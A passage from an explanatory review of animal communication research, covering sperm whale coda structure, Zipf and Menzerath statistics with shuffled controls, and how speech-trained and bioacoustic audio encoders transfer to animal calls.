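The most useful measurement would record the same clicks from many directions at once. If the two bands came from sounds leaving the head along different paths, the delay between those sounds should change with the hydrophone's position, so the bands should move or disappear at some angles. A resonance in the air sac should produce bands at about the same frequencies from every side. Beguš and colleagues have a small version of this test, in which tags on TBB and another whale, Sally, recorded the same 17 codas and the recordings matched almost completely. This favours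 a resonance, but it comes from one pair of whales, and two tags cover few angles.

Such a test would show how the bands arise, but not whether whales use them. To find that out, researchers would have to play back pairs of codas with identical timing, one with the a pattern and one with the i pattern, and see whether whales respond to them differently.

### Looking for two layers of structure

The linguist Charles Hockett thought several features set human language apart, including duality of patterning, in which meaningless units combine into meaningful ones. The sounds of "cat" mean nothing separately, and in a different order they make "act" or "tack". Sharma and colleagues suggested that codas might turn out to be the first example of this in another species.

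The June version of *Rhythm of the Deep* (2026), by the independent researchers Sinha and Chavan, analysed 1,483 codas and presented evidence for two layers that work differently. Within a coda, the kinds of click and their spacing mattered, but the order of the clicks did not. The order of the codas themselves did matter. Sinha and Chavan described this as consistent with an organisation like duality of patterning, and argued that such a structure can be studied without knowing what any of it means. The structure can be studied that way, but duality of patterning requires the larger units to be meaningful. Without evidence of meaning, the analysis shows only patterns made of smaller patterns, which are also found in drumming.

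In the November version, Sinha and Chavan analysed 1,952 codas and claimed only to describe their acoustic organisation. They used existing audio models to turn clicks and whole codas into embeddings, then grouped the clicks and the codas separately into recurring forms. Next, they tried to predict a coda's form from its timing and the forms of its clicks. Accuracy was 14% with timing alone, 10% with click forms alone, and 26% with both. The sound of the clicks therefore seems to add information that their timing leaves out, as the vowel papers also suggest.

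This may not hold for other recordings. Sinha and Chavan had only four independent groups of recordings, and the improvement across them wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.125). With four groups, a two-sided test of this kind can't give a smaller p-value even if the effect appears in all four, so the result isn't evidence against the improvement. But there are other signs that recording conditions matter. Measurements of loudness and background noise alone could identify the form of a click 13% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing among the 12 forms.

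The claim about order between codas changed the most. In the November analysis, knowing the previous coda's form improved predictions of the next by 2.62 bits, which raised the probability given to the correct form about sixfold on average. Also knowing the form of the coda before that added 0.18 bits, raising the probability by about another 13%. This looks like a rule that spans three codas, with each coda's form depending on the two before it.

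But pooling different recordings can make the next coda seem to depend on more than the latest one, even when the whales follow no such rule. In an invented example, whales in one recording alternate between codas A and B (ABABAB), while whales in another alternate between C and B (CBCBCB). In each recording, the latest coda is enough to predict the next. When we pool the recordings, B is sometimes followed by A and sometimes by C, and we have to look one coda further back to know which. The earlier coda identifies the recording, but no whale has to keep track of two codas.

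To check for this, Sinha and Chavan generated artificial sequences that preserved how often one form followed another within each stretch of recording. The real sequences showed no more dependence on the earlier coda than the artificial ones did. In a separate test that allowed for whales repeating the same form several times in a row, the extra gain was only about 0.03 bits. In the November version, they conclude that earlier codas help to predict later ones, but that the results under stricter controls do not establish a general higher-order rule. The whales may still follow such a rule without these recordings showing it.

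### What codas are known to mean

Nobody knows what any coda refers to, or whether codas refer to anything. Sharma and colleagues made no claim about meaning and ran no playback experiments. The first vowel paper states that coda vowels have no established function and might have none.

Codas are most clearly linked to the whales' social lives. Whales exchange codas while socialising and before they leave to forage, but never when they are alone. Young whales appear to learn their clan's codas, and the repertoire identifies the clan. A coda may therefore work partly as a sign of clan membership, much as an accent does.

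Some codas also carry information about the caller. Quintanilha and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers used the timing of 5R1 codas to identify individual whales with 73% to 83% accuracy within three family units. Accuracy fell to 46% when they pooled whales from different units. They could not reliably identify individuals from the timing of 1+1+3 codas, which suggests that this type may signal clan membership more than individual identity.

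Their own results show how easily recording conditions can be mistaken for a whale's voice. A simple classifier using both the timing and the frequencies of codas scored 0.72 at identifying callers, where 1 would be perfect. Its score fell to 0.26 on recordings from dates it had not been trained on. The two tests covered different whales, so the drop doesn't precisely measure the effect of recording conditions. By contrast, a classifier using timing alone identified coda types almost as well on new dates as on old ones, though partly because researchers define the types by timing.

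Gero's team is now recording where the whales are and what they are doing when they produce different kinds of coda. If i-codas were more common before a dive, for example, that would be the first evidence linking a coda vowel to an activity. It still wouldn't show whether the other whales dive because they hear the vowel or because they see the caller go.

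## Whether language-like statistics are evidence of language

Researchers who don't know what a call means can still count how often it occurs, time it, and note what follows it. These measurements follow regular patterns in human languages, and biologists have found some of the same patterns in dolphins, whales, songbirds and gibbons. Biologists disagree about whether these patterns are evidence of language, or even of meaning.

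### Five ways to measure a repertoire

Suppose the squirrel researcher visits another invented colony, records 125 calls and sorts them into four types.

| Call | Times recorded | Length (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Chirp | 60 | 0.1 |
| Bark | 30 | 0.2 |
| Trill | 20 | 0.3 |
| Whine | 15 | 0.4 |

Zipf's law of rank and frequency, named after the linguist George Zipf, relates how often an item occurs to its place in the order from most to least common:

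f(r) = C / r^α

Here f(r) is the count of the item with rank r, C is the count of the most common item, and α is close to 1 in human languages. The squirrels' counts fit the law exactly with α = 1, since 60 ÷ 2 = 30, 60 ÷ 3 = 20 and 60 ÷ 4 = 15. In English, "the" occurs roughly twice as often as "of" and three times as often as "and", according to Scientific American's *Birdsong follows a fundamental law of human language*. Such counts fall on a straight line with slope −α when both axes of a graph are logarithmic, so researchers often speak of a slope of −1.

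Zipf's law of abbreviation is a separate claim that common items tend to be short. One test is to fit ln(duration) = a + b × count and check whether b is negative. b is negative in this colony, and the 125 calls take 24 seconds in total. If the lengths were reversed, with chirps the longest and whines the shortest, the same calls would take 38.5 seconds. Researchers have also applied this test to codes invented by artificial agents.

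Menzerath's law concerns the parts of a sequence. It predicts that longer sequences have shorter parts, and its usual form is

y = a·x^b

where x is the number of parts, y is their average length and b is negative. With b = −0.5, if the notes in a four-note song average 0.4 seconds, those in a sixteen-note song average 0.2. The longer song still takes more time, 3.2 seconds against 1.6, but less than the 6.4 it would take at the original pace. Liao, Ilmanen and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Menzerath's law in crows and humans during cued vocal 'counting'*, describe the usual explanation, which is that shortening the parts saves effort while preserving the information.

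Entropy measures how uncertain we are about the next call before we hear it. If pᵢ is the share of calls that belong to type i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The squirrels' four call types have shares of 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12, which gives an entropy of about 1.79 bits. Four equally common calls would give 2 bits, the maximum for four types.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains once we know the previous call, x:

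H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x)

If a colony's squirrels make only chirps and barks, in equal numbers, and repeat their last call 90% of the time, the entropy is 1 bit per call and the conditional entropy is about 0.47 bits. Knowing the previous call therefore removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the next one.

Zipf's two laws and plain entropy don't depend on the order of the calls. If the researcher cut her recording into single calls and spliced them in random order, all three results would stay the same. Conditional entropy could change. The result for Menzerath's law could also change, because the splicing would mix calls from long and short sequences.

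### Dolphin whistles and random typing

Brenda McCowan, Sean Hanser and Laurance Doyle applied such measures to bottlenose dolphins in *Quantitative tools for comparing animal communication systems* (1999). Doyle works at the SETI Institute, which studies the possibility of life beyond Earth. Its *Animal communication information theory and SETI* explains that the team hoped to learn about possible extraterrestrial communication by studying non-human communication on Earth. A method that doesn't require knowing what the signals mean would be useful for both.

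McCowan and colleagues reasoned that a dolphin that gave the same whistle almost every time would produce a very steep slope and could convey little. One that used all its whistles equally often and in random order would produce a flat line, with plenty of variety but no repetition to help a listener who missed something. Human languages lie in between, with a slope of about −1, and the adult dolphins' whistles had a slope close to that. The researchers took this as a sign that the whistles had the potential to carry a lot of information. They proposed to measure how strongly the order of whistles is constrained, using conditional entropies based on one preceding whistle, then two, then more.

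*Information theory applied to animal communication systems* describes Zipf's method as essentially a detailed look at the components of entropy. Allen (2019) follows similar reasoning in a study of 13 consecutive years of humpback song from eastern Australia, treating the use of sound units as a baseline for a system's capacity for complex communication. Animal repertoires often deviate from Zipf's straight line, which Allen interprets as more redundancy and less potential information.

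In *The use of Zipf's law in animal communication analysis*, Suzuki, Buck and Tyack (2005) objected that a slope like that of human language isn't evidence of language, because processes that convey nothing can also produce it. The best-known example is random typing. For instance, a typist might have a keyboard with two letters and a space bar, and hit each key with equal probability. Any string of letters between two spaces counts as a word.

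To produce a particular word of k letters, the typist must hit k correct letters and then a space, which has probability (1/3)^(k+1). A third of the time, the typist hits the space bar again before typing any letter, and no word results. We exclude those cases by dividing by 2/3, so each word of k letters makes up ½ × (1/3)^k of all words.

| Letters in word | Number of such words | Ranks they occupy | Share of text for each word |
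|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1–2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 4 | 3–6 | 1/18 |
| 3 | 8 | 7–14 | 1/54 |
| 4 | 16 | 15–30 | 1/162 |

With each additional letter, a word's rank roughly doubles and its frequency falls to a third. If frequency is proportional to r^(−α), where r is rank, then 2^α = 3, so α = ln 3 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.58. For a keyboard with M letters, the same reasoning gives α = ln(M + 1) ÷ ln M. With 26 letters, α is about 1.01, almost exactly the value for human languages. The typist's words also follow the law of abbreviation, since longer words are always rarer, even though none of the words mean anything.

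A careful analyst with enough text could still tell the typist from a writer. The typist's words of any given length are all equally common, so word frequency falls in steps, whereas in real text it falls more smoothly. The typist's words also come in random order, so knowing one word doesn't help to predict the next. But a biologist with only a few dozen whistle types usually can't tell whether their frequency falls in steps or smoothly.

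In *The appropriate use of Zipf's law in animal communication studies* (2005), McCowan, Doyle and colleagues replied that they had used the slope to compare repertoires and judge their potential, not to prove that dolphins have language. The reply is fair. But the slope still can't establish meaning, because random typing produces the right slope without any meaning. This is true even though dolphins presumably don't build whistles by adding random pieces until they happen to stop. Conditional entropy is better evidence, since random typing would fail that test, but it shows only that the whistles have an order.

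The slope also depends on how the analyst divides the calls. If the squirrel researcher counts trills and whines as one type, her counts become 60, 35 and 30, and the slope from the most common type to the least common flattens from −1 to about −0.63. *Shannon entropy as a robust estimator of Zipf's Law* finds that different ways of fitting the slope can give misleading results on real data, even when the types are settled, and recommends calculating the entropy instead. That helps with the fitting, but merging two types changes the entropy too.

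Some results hold when the units change. Youngblood (2024), in *Language-like efficiency and structure in house finch song*, sorted syllables at three levels of detail and found strong evidence for both of Zipf's laws and for Menzerath's law. Results for gibbons were less consistent. Clink, Ahmad and Klinck (2020), in *Brevity is not a universal in animal communication*, found that longer phrases had shorter notes, but that the overall evidence for compression depended on the unit of analysis. *Adherence to Menzerath's Law is the exception (not the rule)* reports that the songs of three duetting primate species mostly did not follow that law.

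### Humpback song

Two whale studies published in February 2025 revived the argument. In one, Inbal Arnon, Ellen Garland, Simon Kirby and colleagues analysed eight years of humpback song from New Caledonia. Humpbacks learn their songs from one another. Sound elements form phrases, repeated phrases form themes, and themes form the song.

To get units to count, Arnon and colleagues borrowed a method from research on how babies find words in speech. It uses transitional probability, the chance that one sound follows another, estimated by dividing the number of times the pair occurs by the number of times its first sound occurs. In English, "tty" often follows "pre", as in "pretty", but almost any word might follow "pretty", so the probability tends to dip at the end of a word. They cut the whale songs at such dips and counted the resulting pieces.

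The counts closely followed a Zipfian distribution, according to the University of St Andrews' *New research finds whale song has a human language-like structure* (2025). The lengths of the pieces also fitted the law of abbreviation. The transitions in the song determined where each piece began and ended, which avoids one weakness of the dolphin study. But the analysis still starts from a transcript that sorts the song's elements into types, and Garland says it remains an open question whether the whales hear the pieces as units.

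Garland also rejects the strongest interpretation of the result, saying, "Whale song is not a language; it lacks semantic meaning." The team proposes instead that the distribution makes songs easier to learn. A few very common pieces might give a young whale familiar landmarks in a long stream of sound. Over generations, songs that are easier to learn would survive with fewer changes.

An experiment with people supports the idea that learning can produce this structure without meaning. In *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language*, people played a memory game with meaningless sequences that did not resemble language, and learners passed the sequences on to one another. The sequences gradually developed recurring parts with a skewed distribution strikingly similar to that of words. Since the parts had no meaning either, the players could not have been shaping them to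 express anything.

In 2026 the method gave a similar result for Bengalese finches. Scientific American reports that the researchers cut a few hundred samples of song at uncommon transitions and that the pieces closely matched Zipf's law. Kirby now sees a dividing line between species that learn their signals from others and species whose signals are built in. Richard Futrell, a computational linguist who wasn't involved, thinks the case for a link with learning is growing, but points out that "a million different things" can produce Zipf's law. Earthquake magnitudes, solar flares and city populations all show it. Applying the method to species that don't learn their calls would be a good test of Kirby's idea, because if he is right, their calls should show the pattern less often.

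The other study was about efficiency. Eisenstadt and Beckwith report in *Whale song has remarkable similarities to human speech in terms of efficiency* that Mason Youngblood compared 65,511 sequences from 16 species of whales, dolphins and porpoises with 51 human languages. Eleven of the species followed Menzerath's law, by which longer sequences have shorter parts, at least as strongly as human speech does. For some species, such as humpbacks, Youngblood measured the length of each sound. For others, including sperm whales, Youngblood measured the time from the start of one click to the start of the next, so the parts that shorten are mostly silence.

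Humpbacks followed Menzerath's law more than three times as strongly as any of the 51 languages, while one language, Arapaho, showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. So the law is a poor marker of language. Studies of other animals suggest that it may have more to do with bodies than with language. The songs of deafened canaries and zebra finches still follow the law, and so do the unlearned calls of African penguins.

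Chance can also produce Menzerath's law when total time is limited. If we fill ten seconds with notes drawn at random from a mix of long and short ones, more notes fit when we happen to draw short ones, so sequences with more notes have shorter notes on average. Youngblood tried a model of this kind, which other researchers had developed for birdsong, drawing random elements until they filled the duration of each real sequence. Twelve of the 16 whale species followed Menzerath's law more strongly than their random imitations did, but none of the 51 human languages did. Youngblood concluded that the model was too strict to be informative, because it assumes that physical limits alone determine how long a sequence lasts. That may be right, but the whale results on this test can't be used to argue that whale communication is language-like, because every human language fails the test.

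The law of abbreviation was much rarer. It can be tested only on calls sorted into types, which only five of the species had. Of those five, only humpbacks and blue whales followed it. The blue whales in the study used just two types of call, and the more common type was shorter on average. A species can therefore follow one of the best-known laws of human vocabulary with only two types of call. Only humpbacks followed the law about as strongly as human speech does.

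Youngblood warns that signals with similar form may not have similar functions, since pressure for efficiency can shape signals that have no meaning. In a commentary on the humpback study, Andrew Whiten and Youngblood suggest that whale song might be better compared to music than to language. In National Geographic's *What the science of baby-speak can tell us about whale songs*, Shane Gero of Project CETI goes further and asks whether these "linguistic laws" are "simply biological laws".

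### Small samples and shuffled controls

Small samples also bias entropy estimates downward, making signals look more predictable than they are. Two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, which gives an estimated entropy of 0 bits, and differ half the time, which gives 1 bit. The average estimate is therefore 0.5 bits, although the true value is 1 bit. A standard adjustment, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (K − 1) ÷ (2N ln 2) bits, where K is the number of types that appeared and N is the number of observations. With two tosses, it raises the average to 0.68 bits, which is still too low.

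The problem is worse for conditional entropy because it is estimated from pairs of sounds. With 32 types of sound there are 1,024 possible pairs, and most recordings contain few examples of each. Suppose a researcher has 1,700 pairs of neighbouring sounds from an animal that picks each sound at random, with all 32 equally likely. Without a correction, the previous sound will seem to provide nearly half a bit of information about the next, when it provides none.

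Researchers therefore compare the real sequence with shuffled controls, which contain the same sounds in a scrambled order. A shuffled sequence is just as short, so it has roughly the same bias, and subtracting its result removes most of the error. The remaining difference depends on which sounds the researcher allows to swap places. Imagine one recording that contains only type A and another that contains only type B, perhaps because the two hydrophones made the same call sound different. Within each recording, neighbouring sounds always match. Shuffling across both recordings breaks up many of these matches, so the animals seem to follow a strict rule about order. If we shuffle only within each recording, the shuffled sequence is identical to the real one, and the comparison shows no such rule.

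A sound's position in a song can mislead in a similar way. If a bird opens every song with introductory notes, two of these notes will often be next to each other. This pattern is real, but it doesn't show that one note leads to the next, since both may depend on how far into the song the bird is. A shuffle that swaps only sounds from the same part of a song controls for this.

Sinha and Chavan (2026), in *Structure Across Voices*, show how much the choice of shuffle matters. They compared sperm whale codas, Bengalese finch syllables, marmoset calls, and human phones (single consonants or vowels) from recorded conversations. They took 1,952 sounds from each collection, in blocks of up to 16 that gave 1,700 neighbouring pairs, so that patterns would not be easier to find in one collection just because it had more data. They turned the sounds into embeddings with several frozen encoders (trained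 models used unchanged), then used a clustering program to sort each collection into 16, 24 or 32 groups.

Sinha and Chavan first shuffled the sounds within each block and measured how much more the previous sound revealed about the next in the real order than in the shuffled one. Finches scored by far the highest, at 0.698 bits, followed by whales at 0.136, marmosets at 0.117 and humans at 0.065. The researchers then used a shuffle that preserved the source of each recording and the approximate position of each sound in its block. With this shuffle, whales scored 1.412 bits and finches 1.388, a difference far too small to separate them. The 95% interval for the finches' score minus the whales' ran from −0.379 to 0.418.

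Although the second control was stricter, it produced higher figures. Sinha and Chavan caution against subtracting one set from the other, partly because they also grouped the sounds differently for the second test. The second shuffle may also be looser in one respect. It divides each block into eight positions, so a block of 16 sounds has only about two in each, which leaves little to shuffle unless sounds can move between blocks. Moving them would break up any resemblance among sounds recorded close together, which the ordinary shuffle preserves. Researchers need to say which explanations a shuffle rules out, because a control that is stricter about one may be looser about another.

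Finches also scored highest on repetition under the ordinary shuffle. Sinha and Chavan measured repetition with three compression programs, which shrink a file by finding repeated patterns. Under the stricter shuffle, finches still scored highest with one program, but whales scored higher than finches with the other two.

Human speech came last on all three of the study's main measures under the ordinary shuffle: how much neighbouring sounds depended on one another, how much longer patterns repeated, and how quickly new groups appeared as the sample grew. If these scores measured closeness to language, human speech, the only language in the study, would be the least language-like. It probably came last because it was divided into phones, which are small pieces of words. Comparing codas with whole words or sentences might give a very different ranking. Sinha and Chavan say that their results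 don't rank the communication systems, and nobody knows which level of human speech a coda should be compared with, if any.

Recording conditions may also account for much of the result. Measurements of the spectrum's shape reproduced the overall pattern of scores with a correlation of 0.90, but measurements chosen to reflect recording conditions, duration and similar nuisance factors reached 0.87. Short sounds had to be padded to the encoders' minimum input length, and in an earlier sample padding made up about half of the input for both humans and finches. The encoders may therefore have represented some differences in length or equipment as differences between calls.

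Using the previous two sounds instead of one improved predictions for whales by 0.028 bits, but the 95% interval included zero. It made predictions worse for the other three collections by 0.07 to 0.10 bits. With 32 groups, a program has to learn what follows each of 1,024 possible pairs from a small sample, so the losses may reflect a shortage of data rather than a lack of longer patterns.

### Where the statistics help

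Entropy is most useful for setting limits on how much information a signal can carry. A whale with two types of call can convey at most 1 bit with each choice of type, however complex the rules for using them. In *Information entropy of humpback whale songs*, Suzuki, Buck and Tyack used both human and automated classifiers to turn songs into symbols. They found strong constraints on the order of the sounds, and estimated that the sequence could convey less than 1 bit per second. Such a low rate makes it hard to argue that the order of those units encodes detailed statements, but it doesn't limit what whales might convey by varying the sounds within each type.

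Statistics can also rule out random ordering of an animal's calls, provided that the comparison with shuffled calls controls for recording and position. They are much less useful for ruling out language. Arapaho is a language, yet it doesn't follow Menzerath's law. Animal calls may also fail a test because there is too little data. In Youngblood's study, the estimate for bowhead whales was compatible with either a positive or a negative link between how common a sound is and how long it lasts.

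When the patterns do appear, dips in transitional probability give biologists candidate units to study, and a Zipfian distribution gives them a reason to ask how young animals learn the song. To connect these patterns to meaning, biologists need to know whether particular units or orders occur with particular events, and whether listeners respond differently to them.

The squirrel researcher could make two recordings from the same chirps, barks, trills and whines, one in an order the squirrels commonly use and the other scrambled. Both would have the same Zipf slope, link between frequency and length, and entropy. If squirrels ran for cover when they heard the usual order but kept feeding when they heard the scrambled one, she would know that the order matters to them, but not yet what it means.

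## Whether models trained on human speech or many species carry over

Before playing those two recordings, the squirrel researcher would have to find the chirps, barks, trills and whines in a summer's worth of sound, and she would have time to label only a few of them. Self-supervised learning reduces the labelling because the model trains on unlabelled sound, which doesn't have to come from squirrels. Models trained only on human speech can help to tell individual bats, dogs and marmosets apart, often about as well as models trained on animals. The same speech models also help to tell mosquito species apart by the sound of their wings, so their success with animal calls doesn't show that those calls have something in common with speech.

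### Learning by filling gaps

The speech model HuBERT is an example of self-supervised training. Its developers cut speech into 20-millisecond frames and used a clustering program to sort the frames by sound into a fixed number of groups. Each frame's group number served as its label. The developers then hid stretches of each recording and trained the network to predict the labels of the hidden frames from the sound on either side. Once the network had improved, they sorted the frames again, this time by the network's own embeddings, and repeated the training with these better labels.

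If the same method hid the middle of a squirrel's bark, the network could use the rising start and falling end to predict the peak. After training on enough barks, its embeddings would reflect how barks usually unfold, even though no one had labeled them. They would also reflect any other regular sound in the recordings, such as a creaking gate.

Researchers usually test such a model as a frozen encoder, training only a simple classifier on its embeddings. Cauzinille and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Species Divide*, did this with three speech models. The large version of HuBERT turns each frame into 1,024 numbers, so a one-second bark becomes 50 lists of that length. They averaged the lists:

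x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_T) ÷ T

Here xₜ is the list for frame t and T is the number of frames. For each possible answer, such as "bark" or "trill", the classifier multiplies each of the 1,024 averages by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Only these weights change during training. Because the classifier is so simple, it can succeed only if the embedding already contains the information in an accessible form.

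Averaging across frames discards some information about timing. When Cauzinille and colleagues let the classifier learn how to weight the frames, HuBERT's accuracy at telling ten dogs apart rose from 79% to 90%. They also tested an untrained HuBERT network with random weights, which beat chance by only about 10%. Most of the useful information therefore came from training on speech, not from the network's design.

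### The main animal-sound models

| Model | Sounds used in training | Output |
|---|---|---|
| AVES | animal sounds, or animal and general sounds | embeddings |
| AVEX encoders | animal and general sounds | embeddings |
| Perch 2.0 | mainly birds | species labels and embeddings |
| Dolph2Vec | bottlenose dolphins at one reef | embeddings |
| NatureLM-audio | animal sounds, speech and music, paired with text | written answers |
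| DolphinGemma | Atlantic spotted dolphins | dolphin-like sounds |
| WhAM | music, then sperm whale codas | coda-like sounds |

*AVES* (Hagiwara, 2022) applied HuBERT's training method to animal sounds. After further training on labelled examples, the model outperformed models trained on labelled sounds from the start. AVES-bio, the version trained only on animal sounds, used 360 hours of audio.

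*AVEX* (Miron, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the Earth Species Project, compared many ways of training an encoder. It tested the encoders on 26 datasets, with tasks that included recognising species, recognising individuals and finding call types. The best method was self-supervised training followed by training on labelled sounds, using both animal and general audio. The main collection of animal sounds contained about 12,000 hours, of which about 86% came from a bird archive and only 27 hours came from a marine mammal database.

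Google DeepMind released Perch 2.0 in August 2025. It was trained mainly on bird sounds but also works on whale sounds. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's new bioacoustic model shows the power of generalization* reports that researchers can train a new whale classifier on the model's embeddings in a few hours.

Dolph2Vec is trained specifically on dolphins, learning a set of sound codes and picking the right one for each hidden stretch of audio from among wrong ones. Semenzin and colleagues found that AVES-bio scored 76% on the whistle test where Dolph2Vec scored 82%. Mustun and colleagues used a newer, harder test with ten whistle types and kept each recording session entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. On a score out of 100 that counts rare whistle types as much as common ones, a dolphin-trained model of the same kind as Dolph2Vec got 62.0 and AVES-bio got 54.4, which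 rose to 64.7 after further training on dolphins. Broad training therefore carries over to dolphins, but training on a hundred hours of recordings from the right species still helps.

NatureLM-audio joins an encoder to a language model, so researchers can ask it questions in English. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.0 named the right species for 78% of recordings in a bird test and the right call type for 87% in another. Version 1.1 raised these figures to 81% and 88%, but accuracy on a test of everyday sounds fell from 82% to 36%. Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model, scored 80% on everyday sounds but only 4% on bird species and 2% on call types. A model can't name a bird if it hasn't learned which name goes with which sound, however good its embeddings are.

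Researchers often want models to do more than name a sound. BEANS-Next, a set of tests released in October 2026, also covers measuring sounds, counting calls, putting events in order and learning a new call type from a few examples. Plachouras and colleagues found that existing models did poorly on most of these tasks. They improved NatureLM-audio with ROOTS, a collection of 44 million pairs of sound and text, by training a separate version for each of four groups of tasks. Specialised training can also weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. In *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (2025), blending NatureLM-audio with the language model it was built from restored some of that ability and roughly tripled its accuracy on species absent from its training data.

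DolphinGemma and WhAM generate sounds. Google trained DolphinGemma, announced in April 2025, on recordings from the Wild Dolphin Project, which has followed a community of dolphins in the Bahamas for decades. It predicts the next sound in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. Project CETI built WhAM by taking a music generator that fills in hidden pieces of a recording and training it further on codas.

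### Fifteen encoders on four species

The most direct comparison of speech and animal training is *Neural Representations, Natural Connections* (Arias-Vergara, Hauer and colleagues, October 2026). It tested 15 frozen encoders, 11 trained on human speech, three on animal sounds and one on general audio. The calls came from rock hyraxes (small mammals), zebra finches, little owls and infant marmosets. The classifiers had to identify the caller in all four species and the type of call in all except the owls, whose recordings contained only one type, for a total of seven settings.

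They scored the classifiers by unweighted average recall, the plain average of recall over all classes. Recall for a class is the share of its true examples that the classifier labels correctly. In the invented squirrel colony with 60 chirps, 30 barks, 20 trills and 15 whines, a classifier that labeled every call a chirp would be right 48% of the time. Its recall would be 1 for chirps and 0 for the other three types, so it would score only 0.25, the same as guessing at random among four types. Guessing at random which of the 33 zebra finches made a call would score about 0.03.

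The table gives the highest score in each group. "Spectrum summary" is a standard set of sound measurements that requires no trained encoder.

| Setting | Spectrum summary | Best speech model | Best animal model | Tested difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyrax, caller | 0.328 | 0.456 | 0.474 | −0.019 |
| Finch, caller | 0.455 | 0.581 | 0.485 | +0.119 (significant) |
| Owl, caller | 0.649 | 0.729 | 0.745 | −0.027 |
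| Marmoset, caller | 0.261 | 0.482 | 0.415 | +0.086 (significant) |
| Hyrax, call type | 0.873 | 0.939 | 0.923 | +0.006 |
| Finch, call type | 0.780 | 0.866 | 0.802 | +0.036 (significant) |
| Marmoset, call type | 0.579 | 0.717 | 0.731 | −0.014 |

A positive difference favours speech. The tested difference can differ from the gap between the two best scores, because the researchers chose the encoders using only the training data, and those encoders weren't always the best on the test data. They judged significance by resampling whole recording sessions or callers, so that hundreds of calls from one bird didn't count as hundreds of independent observations.

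Speech models were significantly better in three settings, and animal models in none. In the other four, the difference could be due to chance, but that doesn't prove the two kinds of model are equally good. The owl test, for instance, had only 952 calls. Some of the finch and owl scores for identifying the caller also reflect recognition of the recording session rather than the bird.

All three wins for the speech models depended on Whisper, which the selection procedure chose in nearly every round of those tests. OpenAI trained Whisper to transcribe speech, using hundreds of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts, whereas HuBERT is self-supervised. Without Whisper, the best speech model's score for marmoset callers falls from 0.482 to 0.421, barely above the best animal model's 0.415. The speech group was also more likely to include an encoder that happened to suit the task, because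 it had eleven encoders and the animal group had three.

Arias-Vergara and colleagues also compared closely matched models. Training on many languages instead of English alone never changed the score by more than 0.040. Three of these 14 differences were significant, all in favour of the multilingual model. Adding animal sounds to the training of BEATs, the general audio encoder, changed its score by at most 0.031. Five of these 14 differences were significant, four of them in favour of the original BEATs.

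In 26 of 28 comparisons, the final embeddings of models trained to recognise human voices were worse than the spectrum summary for recognising individual animals. Earlier layers of the same networks worked much better, so the networks captured information about individual animals but lost it in the last stage.

This seems to conflict with *AVEX*, in which Miron and colleagues found that training on animal sounds helped, but much depends on the task. *Beyond the Baseband* (Sarkar, Miron and colleagues, 2026) compares two encoders with the same design. On a test with 264 bird species, the one trained on labelled general audio scored 22%, and the one trained on labelled animal sounds scored 76%. On a test with ten individual bats, they scored 51% and 61%. Most of the animal training consisted of matching birds to species, so it helped more on the bird test, which used the same task. The speech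 models that Cauzinille and colleagues tested scored at most 38% on the same bird test, although they matched a further-trained version of AVES at identifying individual bats and dogs.

### Why the useful layer varies

An encoder processes sound in layers, each of which produces its own embedding. *Beyond task performance* (Nolasco, Cauzinille and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies of self-supervised speech models, which found that early layers mainly capture acoustic properties such as pitch and resonance, middle layers capture consonants and vowels, and deep layers capture words and meaning. Marmoset calls have pitch and resonance but no human words, so we would expect the earlier layers to be more useful for them.

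The results mostly fit this. Cauzinille and colleagues got their best results from layers 3 to 11 of HuBERT's 24, depending on the dataset. The best layers ranged from 4 to 15 in WavLM, a similar model trained to cope with background noise.

However, the best layer also depends on how the model takes in sound. Arias-Vergara and colleagues found that the best layers for identifying callers were 15% to 51% of the way through models that take in the raw sound wave, and 64% to 88% of the way through models that take in patches of a spectrogram. AVES-bio, which takes in raw sound, showed the same pattern as the speech models even though it was trained only on animal sounds. The researchers call the link between input form and best layer an association because the models also differ in other ways.

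Tests that use only a model's last layer can underrate the model. In *Multi-Layer Attentive Probing Improves Transfer of Audio Representations for Bioacoustics* (Miron, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), no single layer was best for every dataset. Combining all the layers raised most models' average classification accuracy by about eight percentage points on BEANS, a widely used collection of animal-sound tests.

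### Physics, general features or sheer quantity

One of several explanations for why models carry over between such different sounds is that similar physical processes produce them. According to The Decoder, Perch 2.0's developers suggest that birds and marine mammals independently evolved similar ways of making sound, in which moving air makes tissue vibrate. Human vocal folds work in much the same way.

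Shared physics doesn't seem to be the main reason speech models carry over to animals. If it were, they should do better on animals that produce sound as we do, but Cauzinille and colleagues found no sign that closeness to humans mattered. Their speech models identified mosquito species from the sound of their wings with up to 79% accuracy, against a chance baseline of 35%. One speech model reached 81% on a test of 50 kinds of everyday and animal sounds, many of which don't come from vibrating tissue in a throat. The tasks differ in difficulty, so these results don't rule out some benefit from shared physics.

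General acoustic features explain these results better. Any model that has to predict or sort sounds benefits from representing loudness, rhythm and the balance of high and low frequencies, whether the sounds are vowels, barks or wingbeats. The Perch 2.0 paper suggests that training on bird sounds is especially good at producing such features, because many species sound so alike that a model has to pick up small differences. Even training on photographs can help, since a spectrogram is also a picture. Chen and Yang found that a network trained first on photographs and then on animal sounds formed clusters that matched the labels better than AVES's clusters in three of five tests on long, noisy recordings.

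Nolasco and colleagues looked for such features directly by trying to predict 88 measurements of each sound from the embeddings of six models. They scored the predictions by R², the share of a measurement's variation that the prediction accounts for. Loudness had the highest R², at 0.76, and pitch the lowest, at 0.33. The low score for pitch is a concern because pitch was among the most useful measurements for telling bird species and individual dogs apart. But the embeddings came only from the last layer, where speech models may have lost such details. The software that measured pitch was also designed for speech and may have mismeasured animal sounds, which would make the models look worse than they are.

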